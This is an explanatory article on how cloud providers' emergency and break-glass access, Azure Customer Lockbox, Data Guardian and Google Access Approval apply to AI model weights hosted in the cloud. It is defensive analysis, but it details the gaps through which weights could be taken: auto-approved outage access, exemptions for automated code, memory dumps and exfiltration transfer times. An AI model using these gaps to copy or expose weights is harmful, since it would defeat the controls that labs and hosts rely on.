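# Emergency access and approval workflows for AI model weights hosted in the cloud

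## What is emergency access in a cloud, and why does it matter for AI model weights?

Emergency access is how a cloud company's staff get into protected systems when something has broken and the usual ways of fixing it have failed. Cloud companies wrote their rules for it mainly with customers' files and databases in mind. AI companies now keep model weights on the same computers. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a model needs to run. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the company that made it, so the rules about who may enter a broken machine, and who has to agree first, directly affect whether that company keeps control of its model.

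Suppose a lab has supplied the weights of a model it developed to a cloud company, the host, which runs the model and sells access to it (a managed model service). At three in the morning, half of the host's inference servers, the machines that compute the model's answers, stop responding. Automatic restarts do not help, and the usual repair tools depend on a network service that went down at the same time. The operator on duty, an engineer whom the host employs or contracts to run and repair its systems, asks to open a command line on one of the failing machines, which has the lab's weights in its memory.

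The case is invented but plausible. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) write that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. Software can work around many of these failures without anybody logging in. But *How Google protects its production services* (Google, 2024) gives disaster recovery as one reason Google's engineers long kept direct access to machines, because higher-level tools may be unavailable during a disaster.

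Several rules govern her request. Under least privilege, she starts with no access to the machine and receives only what the task requires. Google DeepMind applies this principle to weights in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which recommends giving access only to people who need it, and only while they need it. Limiting access in time this way is called just-in-time access. An engineer requests permission for one task and loses it when the time runs out, which at Google is typically in less than a day. Multi-party approval requires at least one other person to agree. That person may work for the host or the customer, and which of the two it is matters a great deal. The approval workflow is the whole sequence of making the request, judging it, granting it for a limited time and recording it.

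If nobody answers, or if the permission system itself has broken, the remaining option is break-glass access, an emergency route around the normal permission rules. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, traces the name to fire alarms behind glass. It defines the mechanism as one that bypasses the authorization system completely, and recommends that few people hold this access and that someone monitor every use. Hospitals use the term for emergency access to patient records. Oracle uses the name Break Glass for nearly the opposite, a procedure in which the customer approves temporary access by Oracle's staff. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, uses the term for an organisation's own emergency administrator accounts. For hosted weights, the relevant definition is the Google engineers', applied to the host's own staff.

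What these rules cover also depends on the meaning of "customer data", which cloud companies usually promise to protect. Google's *Privileged access in Google Cloud* (2025) defines it as data that customers or their end users provide through the services under their account. Weights that a lab loads into its own account on rented machines fit that definition well enough. The status of the weights is less clear in the example, where the host's customers are the people sending prompts and the prompts are their data. There, it depends on what the lab and the host agreed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists the definition of weights as critical data among the things general standards still lack. This does not show that hosts leave weights unguarded, since a host may have strict internal rules that it does not publish.

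### Why encryption in storage does not settle the matter

The lab can encrypt its weights so that a stolen disk is useless without the key. It can also insist on a customer-managed key, an encryption key whose use the customer controls and which may be held entirely outside the host's systems. But these measures don't address the request in the example, because the engineer has not asked for the disk.

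To answer a prompt, the machine turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) reports that homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, was not yet usable at the scale and speed that inference demands, so the weights must be fully decrypted. In an ordinary deployment, the machine fetches the encrypted file when the service starts, obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them into the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the multiplying. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that a single deployment may serve millions of requests with the same weights loaded throughout. If a lab withdraws its key at this stage, it protects the stored file, but the copy in memory remains usable until somebody clears it or shuts the machine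 down.

In a conventional set-up, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless confidential computing is in place, according to *Security Model*, part of the AI lab Cohere's product documentation. Confidential computing means that the hardware seals off part of a machine so that neither the operating system nor the host's administrators can read what is inside. It relies on attestation, which is signed evidence from the hardware about which software the machine is running. In the process that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the sealed part starts up, and the hardware measures its software and signs the result. A key service compares the measurement with the version that the lab has authorised and sends the decryption key only if they match. The key is itself encrypted so that only the sealed part can open it.

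If the engineer restarts the server with a diagnostic version of the software, the measurement no longer matches and the server does not receive the key. To protect the weights, the sealed part also runs with debugging features switched off, so she lacks the tools she would have used to find the fault.

Protecting only the main processor leaves a gap, because weights also pass through the accelerators' memory, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. Nvidia's recent accelerators protect that memory too, but Jain and colleagues note that they do so by controlling who can read it, and leave the weights unencrypted because decrypting them at every pass would be too slow. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defence against the most capable states, adds that the chip makers' threat models leave out physical attacks. For *AI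 Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked leaders in industry, government and civil society what AI security most needs, and confidential computing for weights and similar components came fourth in importance.

### How weights differ from other protected data

A thief who copies a model's weights once has the whole model, whereas a thief who reads one customer's record has only that record. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation and wrote that a thief would have a nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them. Training may cost millions of dollars, but Jain and colleagues observe that a competitor could reuse, adapt or serve a stolen model at negligible marginal cost. A company can change a stolen password, but a lab cannot recall stolen weights. It can cancel accounts and destroy keys, but a decrypted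 file on somebody else's machines depends on neither.

Model weights are easier to steal whole than a lab's knowledge of how to train good models, because weights can be taken as a single file. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes that knowledge as scattered across code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads. Some of it can leak in a short conversation, but a thief generally can't take all of it in one file.

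The weights file is large, but not very large by data-centre standards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the biggest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up a model. Accelerators commonly store each parameter in 16 bits and, as Guo and Tomlinson note, increasingly in 8. A trillion parameters take up two terabytes at 16 bits or one terabyte at 8, and either fits on a portable drive. Sending two terabytes takes a little under half an hour over a connection of ten gigabits per second, and about six months over one throttled to a megabit per second.

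The large size of model weights can thus help protect them, if the host limits how fast data can leave. Thiergart and colleagues propose a physical limit on the bandwidth out of any enclosure that holds weights, so that theft fails even where other measures have failed. Emergency access is therefore much less dangerous when an engineer can inspect a machine but data can leave it only very slowly than when she can attach storage or open a fast connection.

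The number of copies of the weights also matters, because every site that serves the model needs one. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, the newsletter writer elsiejang1 writes that Anthropic has had partnerships with Amazon, Google and Microsoft since November 2025 and runs its models on several kinds of chip with different security designs. A lab with three hosts depends on the emergency access rules of all three.

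### Four routes to the weights

People other than the engineer working at three in the morning might also reach the weights, and a rule that restricts her may not apply to them.

Approved support access is the routine case. Somebody reports a problem, an operator asks for access, one or more people approve it, and the permission expires. Google says that, in the services that log staff access for customers, most staff access to customer data begins with a customer asking for help. It says support staff then see only low-sensitivity data, such as the name of a storage folder.

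Emergency access without approval may involve the same operator and the same honest purpose as approved access, but without the customer's consent. Google states that during an outage its engineers can reach customer data without the customer's approval, although the list of people allowed to touch the resource still applies and the tools log what they do. "Without approval" can mean that the customer did not agree, or that nobody did. For its most security-critical internal services, Google requires a colleague's agreement even in an emergency, except when staff have locked themselves out.

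An insider who misuses access has genuine credentials but a false reason for using them. Guo and Tomlinson list theft, sabotage and careless exposure of models among the things that trusted employees, contractors and administrators might do. Such a person does not need to break in, because a false support ticket or a conveniently timed outage might be enough to justify access. An outsider who has stolen an operator's credentials can try the same things. Legitimate access routes therefore need scrutiny even if nearly everyone who uses them is honest.

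Access under legal order differs from other emergency access because a court or government agency compels the host to act, and everyone involved may be following the rules. Lawyers make the decision instead of engineers. At Google, only the legal team can create a valid justification for such access, and it notifies the customer when the law permits. A lab can end a support request by refusing access, but its refusal may not stop access under a legal order.

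### Asking, recording and preventing

Controls over these routes work in three ways, which public descriptions of cloud security often fail to distinguish. Some controls request permission for access, and Azure Customer Lockbox and Google's Access Approval request it from the customer. Others record access so that somebody can examine it later. A third kind aims to make access technically impossible. AWS, for example, says that several of its core services give operators no technical means of reaching customer data.

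An approval system has little value if approvers cannot say no, as Barrett and colleagues point out. They observe that an engineer may not feel able to refuse a manager or somebody standing over the desk. A lab that receives a request during an outage faces a different pressure, since refusing may keep its own model offline. The scope of the request also matters, because an approver knows what will happen when agreeing to one defined command but not when agreeing to an open command line. Requiring approval also does not stop an operator who finds a way around the workflow or a court that orders access.

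Recording covers more kinds of access, because a host can log emergency and legally compelled access as readily as routine support. But a log that an engineer opened a session on a powerful machine reveals little about what she did there, and Barrett and colleagues warn that a knowledgeable insider can easily evade many session-recording tools. A log can help a colleague reverse a mistaken change to a setting, but it can't undo the copying of weights. Even a perfect log would only identify the operator who copied them, so that the lab could sue. The prospect of being caught will still deter many people, and a fast alarm might interrupt a slow transfer.

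Of the three, only prevention could in principle work on all four routes. AWS makes this claim for customer data, saying that its design guards against "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". But Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that parties outside a cloud company can find it hard to verify restrictions on its operators, and a company that builds the barrier may also be able to change it.

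Prevention also keeps the engineer out when she has a good reason to get in. With a database that could be a disaster, because the broken machine may hold the only current version of somebody's records. An inference server holds a copy of weights that also exist elsewhere, so the host can often wipe it and load the model on another machine. But the host loses the chance to look inside and find out why the server failed, which may be what it needs most if the same fault is stopping every replacement.

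## How does Azure Customer Lockbox work, and what does it leave out?

Azure Customer Lockbox is a feature of Microsoft's Azure cloud that requires Microsoft engineers to get a customer's approval before opening the customer's data. It applies to ordinary repairs, whether the customer reported the fault or Microsoft found it, but only if the customer has turned it on. Only a Global Administrator, the most powerful role in the customer's organisation, can do so, and the customer needs a support plan at the "Developer" level or above. The analyst Miller (2026) adds in *Azure Lockbox Helps Customers Control Data Access by Microsoft* that the feature itself is free, but that companies that buy Azure support from a third party may be unable to use it.

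### From support ticket to expiry

Suppose a lab rents virtual machines in Azure and loads its own weights onto them, so the weights are clearly customer data. One machine keeps failing, and the lab opens a support ticket after trying to fix it. A Microsoft engineer investigates using standard tools and service-generated data. If those don't explain the fault, the engineer either requests higher permissions through Microsoft's internal just-in-time system or passes the problem to a colleague on the Azure engineering team, who makes the request.

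The internal system operates whether or not the customer has enabled Customer Lockbox. According to Microsoft's *Identity and access management overview*, engineers start with no standing access to customer content and no privileged access to the production environment, the machines that run live services. Before an engineer can request access, she must pass screening, complete training and get a manager's approval. She repeats the training every year and the screening every two years. The request tool, which Microsoft also calls Lockbox, automatically rejects anything outside her role and passes the rest to an authorised reviewer. She works from a locked-down computer with restricted software and blocked USB ports. These restrictions make it harder to carry weights away on a portable drive, but they don't limit what the server can send over the network.

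For an Azure request, the system checks which resources the engineer wants to reach, what level of permission she needs, and whether she is using an isolated identity or multifactor authentication. Microsoft says the request "might" also need approval from someone at Microsoft, such as a support lead or an engineering manager. Its general overview, however, describes a reviewer's approval as a normal part of the process, so the two descriptions don't make clear how often software alone grants an Azure request.

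Microsoft contacts the customer only if the request requires direct access to customer data, in which case it emails the people who can approve it. For requests about particular resources, such as a storage account or a virtual machine, these are the owners of the subscription (the part of the customer's account that contains the resources) and anyone with the narrower role of Azure Customer Lockbox Approver for Subscription. For requests about the tenant, the organisation's whole directory of users and permissions, only Global Administrators can approve. Requests about a lab's weights would normally go to the subscription's approvers.

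Lockbox recognises only the roles that were active before it began to process the request. This can catch out the many organisations that, as a security precaution, give nobody permanent ownership of a subscription and have staff activate the role when they need it. An owner who activates the role after seeing the email is too late to approve the request. A lab can avoid this by permanently assigning the narrower approver role to a few people.

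Microsoft nearly changed the tenant-level rule in 2026. In June, Topedia's *New admin role in Microsoft Entra* reported a role called Entra Customer Lockbox Approver (Entra is Microsoft's identity system), which would have let customers make these decisions without a Global Administrator. Microsoft's description, preserved in *Entra Customer Lockbox Approver* (2026), allowed holders to approve or deny support engineers' requests for data in Entra. Microsoft deleted the description on 1 July, with a note that the role is gone "until the team give the go-ahead" (*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2026). The change would have mattered little for weights anyway, because it did not apply to subscriptions.

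The approver opens the request in Azure's web portal, where she can also read the original support ticket, and approves or denies it. If nobody answers within four days, the request expires and the engineer gets no access, which is the right default for weights. Requests in Microsoft's separate Lockbox for Microsoft 365, its office software, expire after 12 hours.

If the approver agrees, the engineer has access for the period stated in the request. The Microsoft 365 version caps this at four hours, while Microsoft's description of the Azure version gives no maximum. Even four hours would be more than enough time to steal weights over a fast connection, so an approver who wants to protect them should care more about what the engineer can do than how long the access lasts. Microsoft says only that what an approved engineer can reach depends on the service and on how the customer's system is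 designed and configured.

Azure then logs the request's creation, approval, denial or expiry, in the activity log for a subscription and in Entra's audit log for a tenant. The listed events for both logs leave out the commands the engineer ran. The Microsoft 365 version of Lockbox does record the engineer's actions, under the name "Microsoft Operator". When Microsoft first announced Lockbox for Azure virtual machines, it suggested that customers use the monitoring software on the machine itself to see what happened there. A lab would have to set that up before the engineer gets access.

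Some customers can also get a monthly report on each use of the just-in-time system to reach their resources. Microsoft's *Transparency logs (preview)* says the report is intended for governments and regulated industries. It lists the engineer's role and office location, the service accessed and the maximum time allowed. Because the report tracks the internal system rather than Lockbox, it might reveal access that the customer never approved. It omits government requests for data and access to data-centre hardware. In Microsoft's July 2024 description, the report was still in preview and customers had to apply for it.

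### What the "OpenAI" entry covers

Lockbox applies only to the services that Microsoft lists. There were 42 in June 2025, and Topedia counted the same number a year later. The list includes virtual machines, Azure Storage and Azure's service for running containers (packaged software), so a lab that manages its own weights on these services can use Lockbox. Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's service for training and deploying models, is not on the list, although a lab using it may well keep the model files in Azure Storage.

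The list also includes Azure AI Services and, without further explanation, "OpenAI". Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through a managed service called Azure OpenAI. Microsoft's security guidance for Azure OpenAI confirms that the service supports Lockbox, but Lockbox is off by default and the customer must configure it. According to the guidance, Lockbox is for reviewing requests when Microsoft "needs to access your data". Microsoft's *Azure security baseline for Cognitive Services*, which uses an older name for Azure AI Services, has the same wording.

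"Your data" here means the data of the company that buys the service. Microsoft says the service processes prompts and answers, uploaded files, stored conversations, and the examples customers supply to fine-tune a model (train it further for their own purpose). It also promises that a fine-tuned model is available only to the customer whose examples produced it. A request to open such a model would therefore plausibly need the customer's approval, though Microsoft does not say so outright. Encryption would not settle the matter, because Microsoft promises to encrypt these models in storage only when they are not deployed.

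The customer's data does not include the base model, whose weights came from OpenAI. A bank that sends prompts to the service has no claim on those weights and no reason to decide who may see them. Lockbox sends its requests to people in the customer's organisation, and OpenAI has no part in the process as Microsoft publicly describes it. OpenAI could still have a right of approval under its private agreements with Microsoft.

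The base weights still have some protection. Microsoft's internal rules govern privileged access to the production environment, which includes the machines that run the models. The engineer in the three-in-the-morning example would therefore still need temporary permission from Microsoft's own system. But Microsoft's documents identify only Microsoft approvers for her request, and the "OpenAI" entry on the Lockbox list does not mean that Lockbox covers the base weights.

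Even a customer's prompts are not always subject to Lockbox. Microsoft's systems look for signs of misuse, and authorised employees can read the prompts and answers that those systems flag. The employees make just-in-time access requests, which their team managers approve. Some customers can obtain an exemption from this human review, but otherwise Microsoft describes no step in which the customer agrees to the review.

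### When Microsoft does not ask

Microsoft lists the cases in which an engineer can proceed without a Lockbox request. The first is an emergency that falls outside standard operating procedures and requires urgent action to restore access to online services, prevent the corruption or loss of customer data, or investigate a security or abuse incident. Microsoft calls these "break glass" events and gives a major service outage as an example. It says they are rare and usually do not require access to customer data.

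Microsoft added investigating incidents to the exclusion between July 2024 and June 2025. The earlier version covered only restoring services and preventing corruption or loss of data, though it already gave a security incident as an example of something that might demand immediate attention. The change widens the exclusion considerably, because an investigation can start from a suspicion and continue for weeks, whereas an outage ends when the service is running again. The action must still be urgent, but Microsoft decides what is urgent, and its description includes no test that a customer could apply. Nor does Microsoft say there whether the customer learns of the access afterwards.

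A failure of half the inference servers running a popular model would easily fit the emergency exclusion. Even if the lab ran the model on machines it rented, with Lockbox enabled, Microsoft could treat a wider Azure outage as an emergency and skip the Lockbox request. It would be much harder for Microsoft to describe a single failing machine as an emergency.

The second exclusion is inadvertent exposure, in which an engineer repairing Azure itself comes across customer data without looking for it. Microsoft's example is a network team that records traffic on a device to diagnose a fault and captures some customer data. Microsoft says such cases rarely expose meaningful amounts. That is probably more reassuring for weights than for personal records, since a small fragment of a terabyte-sized file is of little use, while a single medical record can do harm. A memory dump from a crashed server,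 which engineers also use to diagnose faults, could be worse because it may contain a large part of the model.

External legal demands for data don't trigger Lockbox requests either. In its guidance for the Microsoft 365 version, Microsoft says that Lockbox doesn't protect against demands from law enforcement, but that Microsoft tries to redirect whoever is asking to the customer. Miller, writing in April 2026, still found exceptions for emergencies, accidental exposure and legal demands.

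Microsoft says that the controls on its access to customer data in its core services align with NIST 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US standards institute, and that SOC 2 audits validate them. It does not claim that emergency access is exempt from controls. Microsoft explains that in a SOC 2 Type 2 audit, an outside auditor judges whether a company designed its controls properly and whether they worked over a stated period. For Azure, the controls listed in Microsoft's overview include just-in-time access and the locked-down workstations. The overview lists customer approval as an audited control for Microsoft 365 but not for Azure, though the full audit reports may cover more than this summary.

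These audits are good evidence that the internal system exists and that people generally follow it, but much weaker evidence about any single instance of access. A lab can't learn from an auditor's opinion on a period of operation whether a particular engineer had a good reason to enter a machine, or what the engineer copied there. And because Microsoft's assurance refers to customer data, a lab has to infer how Microsoft treats a partner's base weights from the general rules for production systems.

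### Data Guardian

Microsoft has announced a stricter arrangement for Europe, called Data Guardian, in *Announcing comprehensive sovereign solutions empowering European organizations*. Under Data Guardian, Microsoft staff who live in Europe must approve all remote access by the company's engineers to the systems that store and process customers' data there, and they monitor that access in real time. Microsoft also records the access in a tamper-evident ledger, a log in which later changes can be detected. Microsoft says in a paper on its European commitments that Data Guardian covers Azure, Microsoft 365 and its other commercial cloud services.

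Under Data Guardian, Microsoft employees approve access, and the customer has no say in the decision. Data Guardian changes where those employees live, which may matter most to a government worried about foreign access. The live supervision matters more to a lab worried about the theft of weights, because a supervisor who sees an engineer start a large transfer can stop it, if they understand the commands on the screen.

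Data Guardian has another advantage for weights that Microsoft does not advertise. Lockbox applies only when a request needs customer data, while Data Guardian, as Microsoft describes it, applies to remote access to the systems themselves. A server in Europe that answers customers' prompts has the base weights in its memory, so a rule about who may access the server should protect both the weights and the customers' data. If "all remote access" is meant literally, the rule also applies in emergencies, when Microsoft need not send a Lockbox request. Microsoft's announcement gives no emergency exception, but it is short, and an operational procedure might contain one.

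It is unclear how much of this is in operation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Promises to Keep European Cloud Data in Europe* (2025) reports that Microsoft made the announcement on 16 June 2025 and planned to make the wider package generally available by the end of that year. In product documentation from March 2026, Microsoft describes the controls in the present tense and says that eligible customers can register to receive Data Guardian logs. But in May 2026, a Microsoft product page still appeared to mark the feature "Coming soon". The feature applies only to data centres in the European Union and EFTA countries, so a copy of the same weights in Virginia would remain under the ordinary rules.

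### What a refusal can stop

When a customer denies a Lockbox request, Microsoft rejects the engineer's request for higher permissions and takes no further action on it, so the fault may remain. A lab that runs its own weights on rented machines can often accept this, since it can delete the broken machine and start another. Lockbox lets such a lab veto access during routine support and ask, for example, why an engineer needs to see a machine's memory to repair its network connection.

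A lab's refusal applies to the request it refused, and Microsoft does not say that it prevents later access. If the fault then spreads across a region, the emergency exclusion may let the same engineer in without asking the lab again. A refusal also does not stop an insider who bypasses the request system, and the lab gets no chance to refuse if its data is in a service that Lockbox does not support.

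Miller advises managing encryption keys properly first and treating Lockbox as an addition, mainly for the audit trail. Microsoft says its employees cannot directly access keys that customers keep in its key vaults. For weights, this protection helps most when the model isn't running. A lab that controls its own machines can strengthen its refusal of an access request by shutting them down and withdrawing the key, but it has to know that someone is seeking access. If Microsoft runs the model as its own service, Microsoft controls the machines, and the lab can require a shutdown only if their contract allows it.

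## How does Google's Access Approval work, and when is approval skipped?

Google Cloud's Access Approval requires Google staff to get a customer's approval before they open the customer's data. It serves much the same purpose as Azure Customer Lockbox, but Google shows customers more of what happens when it skips approval. Google also lets some customers tie approval to an encryption key they control. Like Lockbox, Access Approval protects customer data, so it can cover a lab's weights if the lab has loaded them into its own account.

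### Recording, asking and refusing the key

Google sells Access Approval alongside two related products, Access Transparency and Key Access Justifications. Access Transparency records what Google's staff do with a customer's data, and the customer must turn it on before using Access Approval, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*. Access Approval adds a request for the customer's approval before staff access the data. With Key Access Justifications, a Google system that needs to use a customer's encryption key sends a code for the reason, and the key system can refuse if the customer has not allowed that reason.

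Google offers Key Access Justifications only within Assured Workloads, its service for customers with special regulatory needs, according to Google Cloud's *Overview of Key Access Justifications*. Some of the packages a customer can choose only log the reason for each request to use a key, while others let the customer refuse requests based on the reason. In a few packages, a company outside Google holds the key and enforces the refusal.

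Key Access Justifications controls only the decryption of stored data, so, like other key controls, it does not protect weights already loaded into a server's memory.

### One request, from email to log

Suppose a lab keeps its weights in a Cloud Storage bucket, a kind of online folder, and runs them on rented TPUs, Google's AI chips. The model stops loading, the lab opens a support case, and a Google engineer concludes she has to look inside the bucket.

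The Google employee's request states which resource she wants to access, why, and when the access would expire. It also gives the country where her office is and the country she is currently in. Google Cloud's *Anatomy of an Access Approval request* shows a sample in which the reason is a numbered support case and the request expires after five days. Google emails the request to up to 50 addresses or sends it to a message queue that the lab's software can read.

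Approving an access request requires the approver role, which the lab can give to a software account as well as to people. The lab could write a program that dismisses every request for the bucket unless, for example, its case number matches a case that the lab's own staff opened. One of Google's settings does part of this by restricting requests to those with a case number that the customer can look up.

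The approver should check how much the request covers. Approving access to a bucket opens every file in it, and a Google engineer can also request access to a whole project, which contains a set of related resources. A lab can state a preference for narrow requests, but Google promises only to ask its staff to follow it "when possible", according to Google Cloud's *AccessApprovalSettings*. Keeping the weights in a project with little else in it is safer, because then nobody needs to open that project to fix something unrelated.

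The approver also chooses when the access ends. Google recommends a default of 30 days, which is very long for a file that somebody could copy in half an hour, but the approver can pick a much shorter period. If nobody answers within 14 days, or before the request expires, Google dismisses the request and the engineer does not get access. Actively dismissing the request also denies access, but it prompts the engineer to follow up, according to Google Cloud's *Approving Access Approval requests*.

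If the approver agrees, Access Approval signs the request with a cryptographic key so the lab can later check that nobody has altered it. Any Google employee with the same justification and a matching location, not just the engineer who asked, can use the approval until it expires. The approval gives them no new permissions inside Google, so each must already have the necessary internal access.

The lab can revoke the approval at any time, and access also ends when the support case closes. But Google Cloud warns in its developer documentation that revoking one approval doesn't end access under any other approval the lab has given for the same bucket.

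Access Transparency then logs what the engineer did. Since March 2021, those logs have also recorded which approval authorised the access, according to Google Cloud's *Release notes*. In December 2025, Google added a downloadable report of its staff's access across a customer's organisation, which should make it easier to notice when several engineers have used one approval.

All this assumes that the lab has left Access Approval in its default mode, in which every request needs a decision. In Streamlined Support mode, Google's systems instantly approve access for support cases that the customer opened. In Transparency mode, they approve every request and record the access. Projects can inherit their mode from a parent organisation, so the team responsible for the weights should check which one applies.

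### The reason codes

The codes below come from Google Cloud's *Justification reason codes* and apply to requests for keys. Access Transparency uses similar codes in its logs, but Google Cloud warns customers not to treat the two sets as equivalent.

| Code | When Google's systems use it |
|---|---|
| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` | The customer's own account uses the data, directly or through a service |
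| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION` | Automated systems index, cache, back up or otherwise maintain the data |
| `MODIFIED_CUSTOMER_INITIATED_ACCESS` and `MODIFIED_GOOGLE_INITIATED_SYSTEM_OPERATION` | As in the two rows above, but in the past seven days Google has made an emergency access in the same project or folder, or reset the organisation's root account |
| `CUSTOMER_INITIATED_SUPPORT` | Staff work on a case that the customer opened |
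| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_SERVICE` | Staff debug a complex problem, repair failed storage or offer proactive support |
| `GOOGLE_RESPONSE_TO_PRODUCTION_ALERT` | Staff check whether a suspected outage affects the customer, or secure backup and recovery |
| `GOOGLE_INITIATED_REVIEW` | Staff look into security, fraud, abuse or compliance |
| `THIRD_PARTY_DATA_REQUEST` | Google responds to a legal request or legal process |
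| `CUSTOMER_AUTHORIZED_WORKFLOW_SERVICING` | An internal fault prevents a more exact code, or a service does not support Key Access Justifications |
| `REASON_NOT_EXPECTED` | A service involved has not fully adopted Key Access Justifications |
| `REASON_UNSPECIFIED` | No reason is available, for example because of a bug |

The two codes that begin with "MODIFIED" appear on routine key requests in the week after an emergency access, so a lab could use them to detect that one has occurred. It could set its key system to refuse requests with those codes until its security staff had investigated. But none of its servers could decrypt a fresh copy of the weights during that time, so the lab would risk causing an outage itself.

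The code for an internal fault is more of a problem because it can appear for support access by Google's staff as well as for the customer's own work. Google recommends that customers allow it, to avoid outages. A lab that does so could still let Google's staff gain access, even if it refuses all the codes for staff access, though only while Google's systems are failing to produce the right code.

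### When Google does not wait for an answer

Automatic approval is the exception that matters most for emergency access. During a time-sensitive outage, Google's systems can approve a request without customer action and log it as "auto approved". Google also uses this status for access that responds to legal requests. The engineer in the three-in-the-morning example could therefore enter a lab's rented machine without the lab's consent, but the lab would later find the entry in its approval history and the details in its Access Transparency logs.

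Google says such access previously produced no approval request. The change gives customers better information but no more power to refuse access. To interrupt a copy in progress, a lab would have to notice the entry and reach someone at Google very quickly.

Access Approval has had this exception since its launch. Google Cloud's *Introducing Access Approval and new Access Transparency services* listed exemptions for access that the law required or that staff needed to resolve a current outage or security incident. Google's current descriptions of automatic approval mention outages and legal requests but no longer security incidents. Staff investigating a security incident may now need approval, whereas Microsoft has added such investigations to its exclusions. But Google may simply have shortened the description.

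Other kinds of access produce neither an approval request nor an Access Transparency log. Google Cloud's *Access Transparency exclusions* lists them, and the same exclusions apply to Access Approval.

Google does not log access that the law forbids it to disclose, so the lab sees no trace of it. Access for a legal request that Google may disclose should appear in the log as automatically approved.

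Access Approval also doesn't cover access that the customer has granted through its own permission settings. For example, a lab might give a Google engineer an account in its project while the two companies tune a model for TPUs. The engineer's actions go into the lab's ordinary audit logs, if it has turned those on. This exclusion is the easiest for a lab to manage, because it can review its own permissions and remove the engineer when the work ends.

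Access that does not target customer data is also exempt. Google's example is an employee who queries the average size of records in a database shared by many customers, which would reveal nothing about anyone's weights. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to an engineer who repairs a physical server without seeking the model in its memory. The names of projects, machines and buckets are also exempt, although a careless bucket name could reveal the existence of an unreleased model.

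The last exclusion, for Google's standard automated code, probably covers far more activity than the others. A cloud storage service constantly copies, moves and checks its customers' files, and nobody could approve each operation by hand. But an insider could try to exploit the exclusion by writing a program that copies the lab's bucket and running it as if it were part of the service.

Google relies on code review to prevent that. Before an automated job gets access, a check called code authorization verifies that the job comes from code that engineers have checked into production. That code must have passed a security and privacy review by more than one person, including a verified owner of the source code. Binary Authorization for Borg applies similar checks when staff deploy software on Borg, the system that runs Google's computing clusters. Binary Authorization alerts a service's owners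 if software does not meet the requirements, and a central security team watches for exceptions.

An insider would therefore have to persuade a colleague to approve the malicious code, hide it well enough that the reviewers missed it, or defeat the check itself. These are real obstacles, especially for somebody acting alone. But the lab has no part in the review, and Google wrote in 2020 that customers could not see the logs of exceptions either, so an ordinary software release remains a possible route to the weights. Key Access Justifications doesn't help much here, because Google instructs customers to allow system operations by default in *Set default Key Access Justifications policy*.

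### Requiring the lab's own signature

If customers want no staff access without their signature, Google recommends that they sign approvals with a key they manage and that they control that key with Key Access Justifications.

By default, Google owns the key that signs approvals, so it can produce a valid automatic approval by itself. Using the lab's own key instead probably does not prevent this, because the lab has to give Access Approval's software account permission to sign with that key, and the software could presumably use that permission for automatic approvals too. With Key Access Justifications, each signature request includes the reason for the access, and Access Approval can process the request only if the key's policy allows that reason. If the lab's policy does not allow production alerts as a reason, an engineer responding to an outage should get no signature and no access.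 This arrangement is strongest when another company holds the key outside Google's systems and enforces the policy there.

This signing key is separate from the key that encrypts the stored weights, and a lab can set a policy on each. If the lab refuses staff access in the encryption key's policy, an engineer who reaches the file still can't read it. Refusing staff access in the signing key's policy can also help protect a running server, because Access Approval covers virtual machines as well as stored files, but this works only against engineers who go through the approval system.

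Under this arrangement, a Google engineer responding to an outage would have to reach someone at the lab who could judge the request and, if necessary, change the policy, rather than entering at once and leaving a record. If that person were asleep, the fault would last longer. Google cautions that refusing requests under its service and troubleshooting code makes services less reliable and hampers its recovery from outages.

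Some customers may not need to build this themselves. In July 2026, Google Cloud still stated in its overview that it automatically disabled automatic approval for two packages, EU Data Boundary with Access Justifications and Sovereign Controls by Partners. By September, that statement was gone. Google may have changed the rule or only the page, so a lab that depends on the rule should ask Google to confirm it in writing.

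Google warns that its support response times "may be dramatically increased" even under ordinary Access Approval. Its uptime guarantees do not cover disruption to the extent that a customer's use of the feature contributes to it. Google advises against turning the feature on for projects that may need high availability and rapid support.

A popular model needs both protection for its weights and fast repairs. The machines that answer prompts hold the same weights as the lab's stored copy, so if the lab required approval only for the project containing that copy, a thief would target the machines instead. A lab that can move its traffic to another region or host can more easily require approval everywhere and accept slower repairs.

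### Which services it covers

Access Approval covers most of what a lab needs to run its own model. Google Cloud's *Supported services* lists Cloud Storage, virtual machines and their disks, Cloud TPU, and Google Kubernetes Engine, which runs containers across many machines, and gives no special limits for any of them. Google made Access Approval generally available for Cloud Storage in November 2024 and for TPUs in September 2025. A customer's account picks up newly supported services by default, but a lab that chose its services one by one before September 2025 would have to add TPUs itself.

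*Securing the Agentic Era* (Dooskin, 2026) reported that Google folded Vertex AI, its platform for building and serving models, into a product called Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026. The platform is on the list, but Google Cloud states that Access Transparency does not log staff access when customers use their own containers to serve models they trained. Google also makes exceptions for some forecasting and explanation tools.

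A lab that brought its own model to Vertex AI might well serve it this way, because large models often need specialised serving software. Since Access Approval shares Access Transparency's exclusions, the lab should expect to receive neither an approval request nor an access log. It would have both if it ran the same container on Google Kubernetes Engine, which does similar work.

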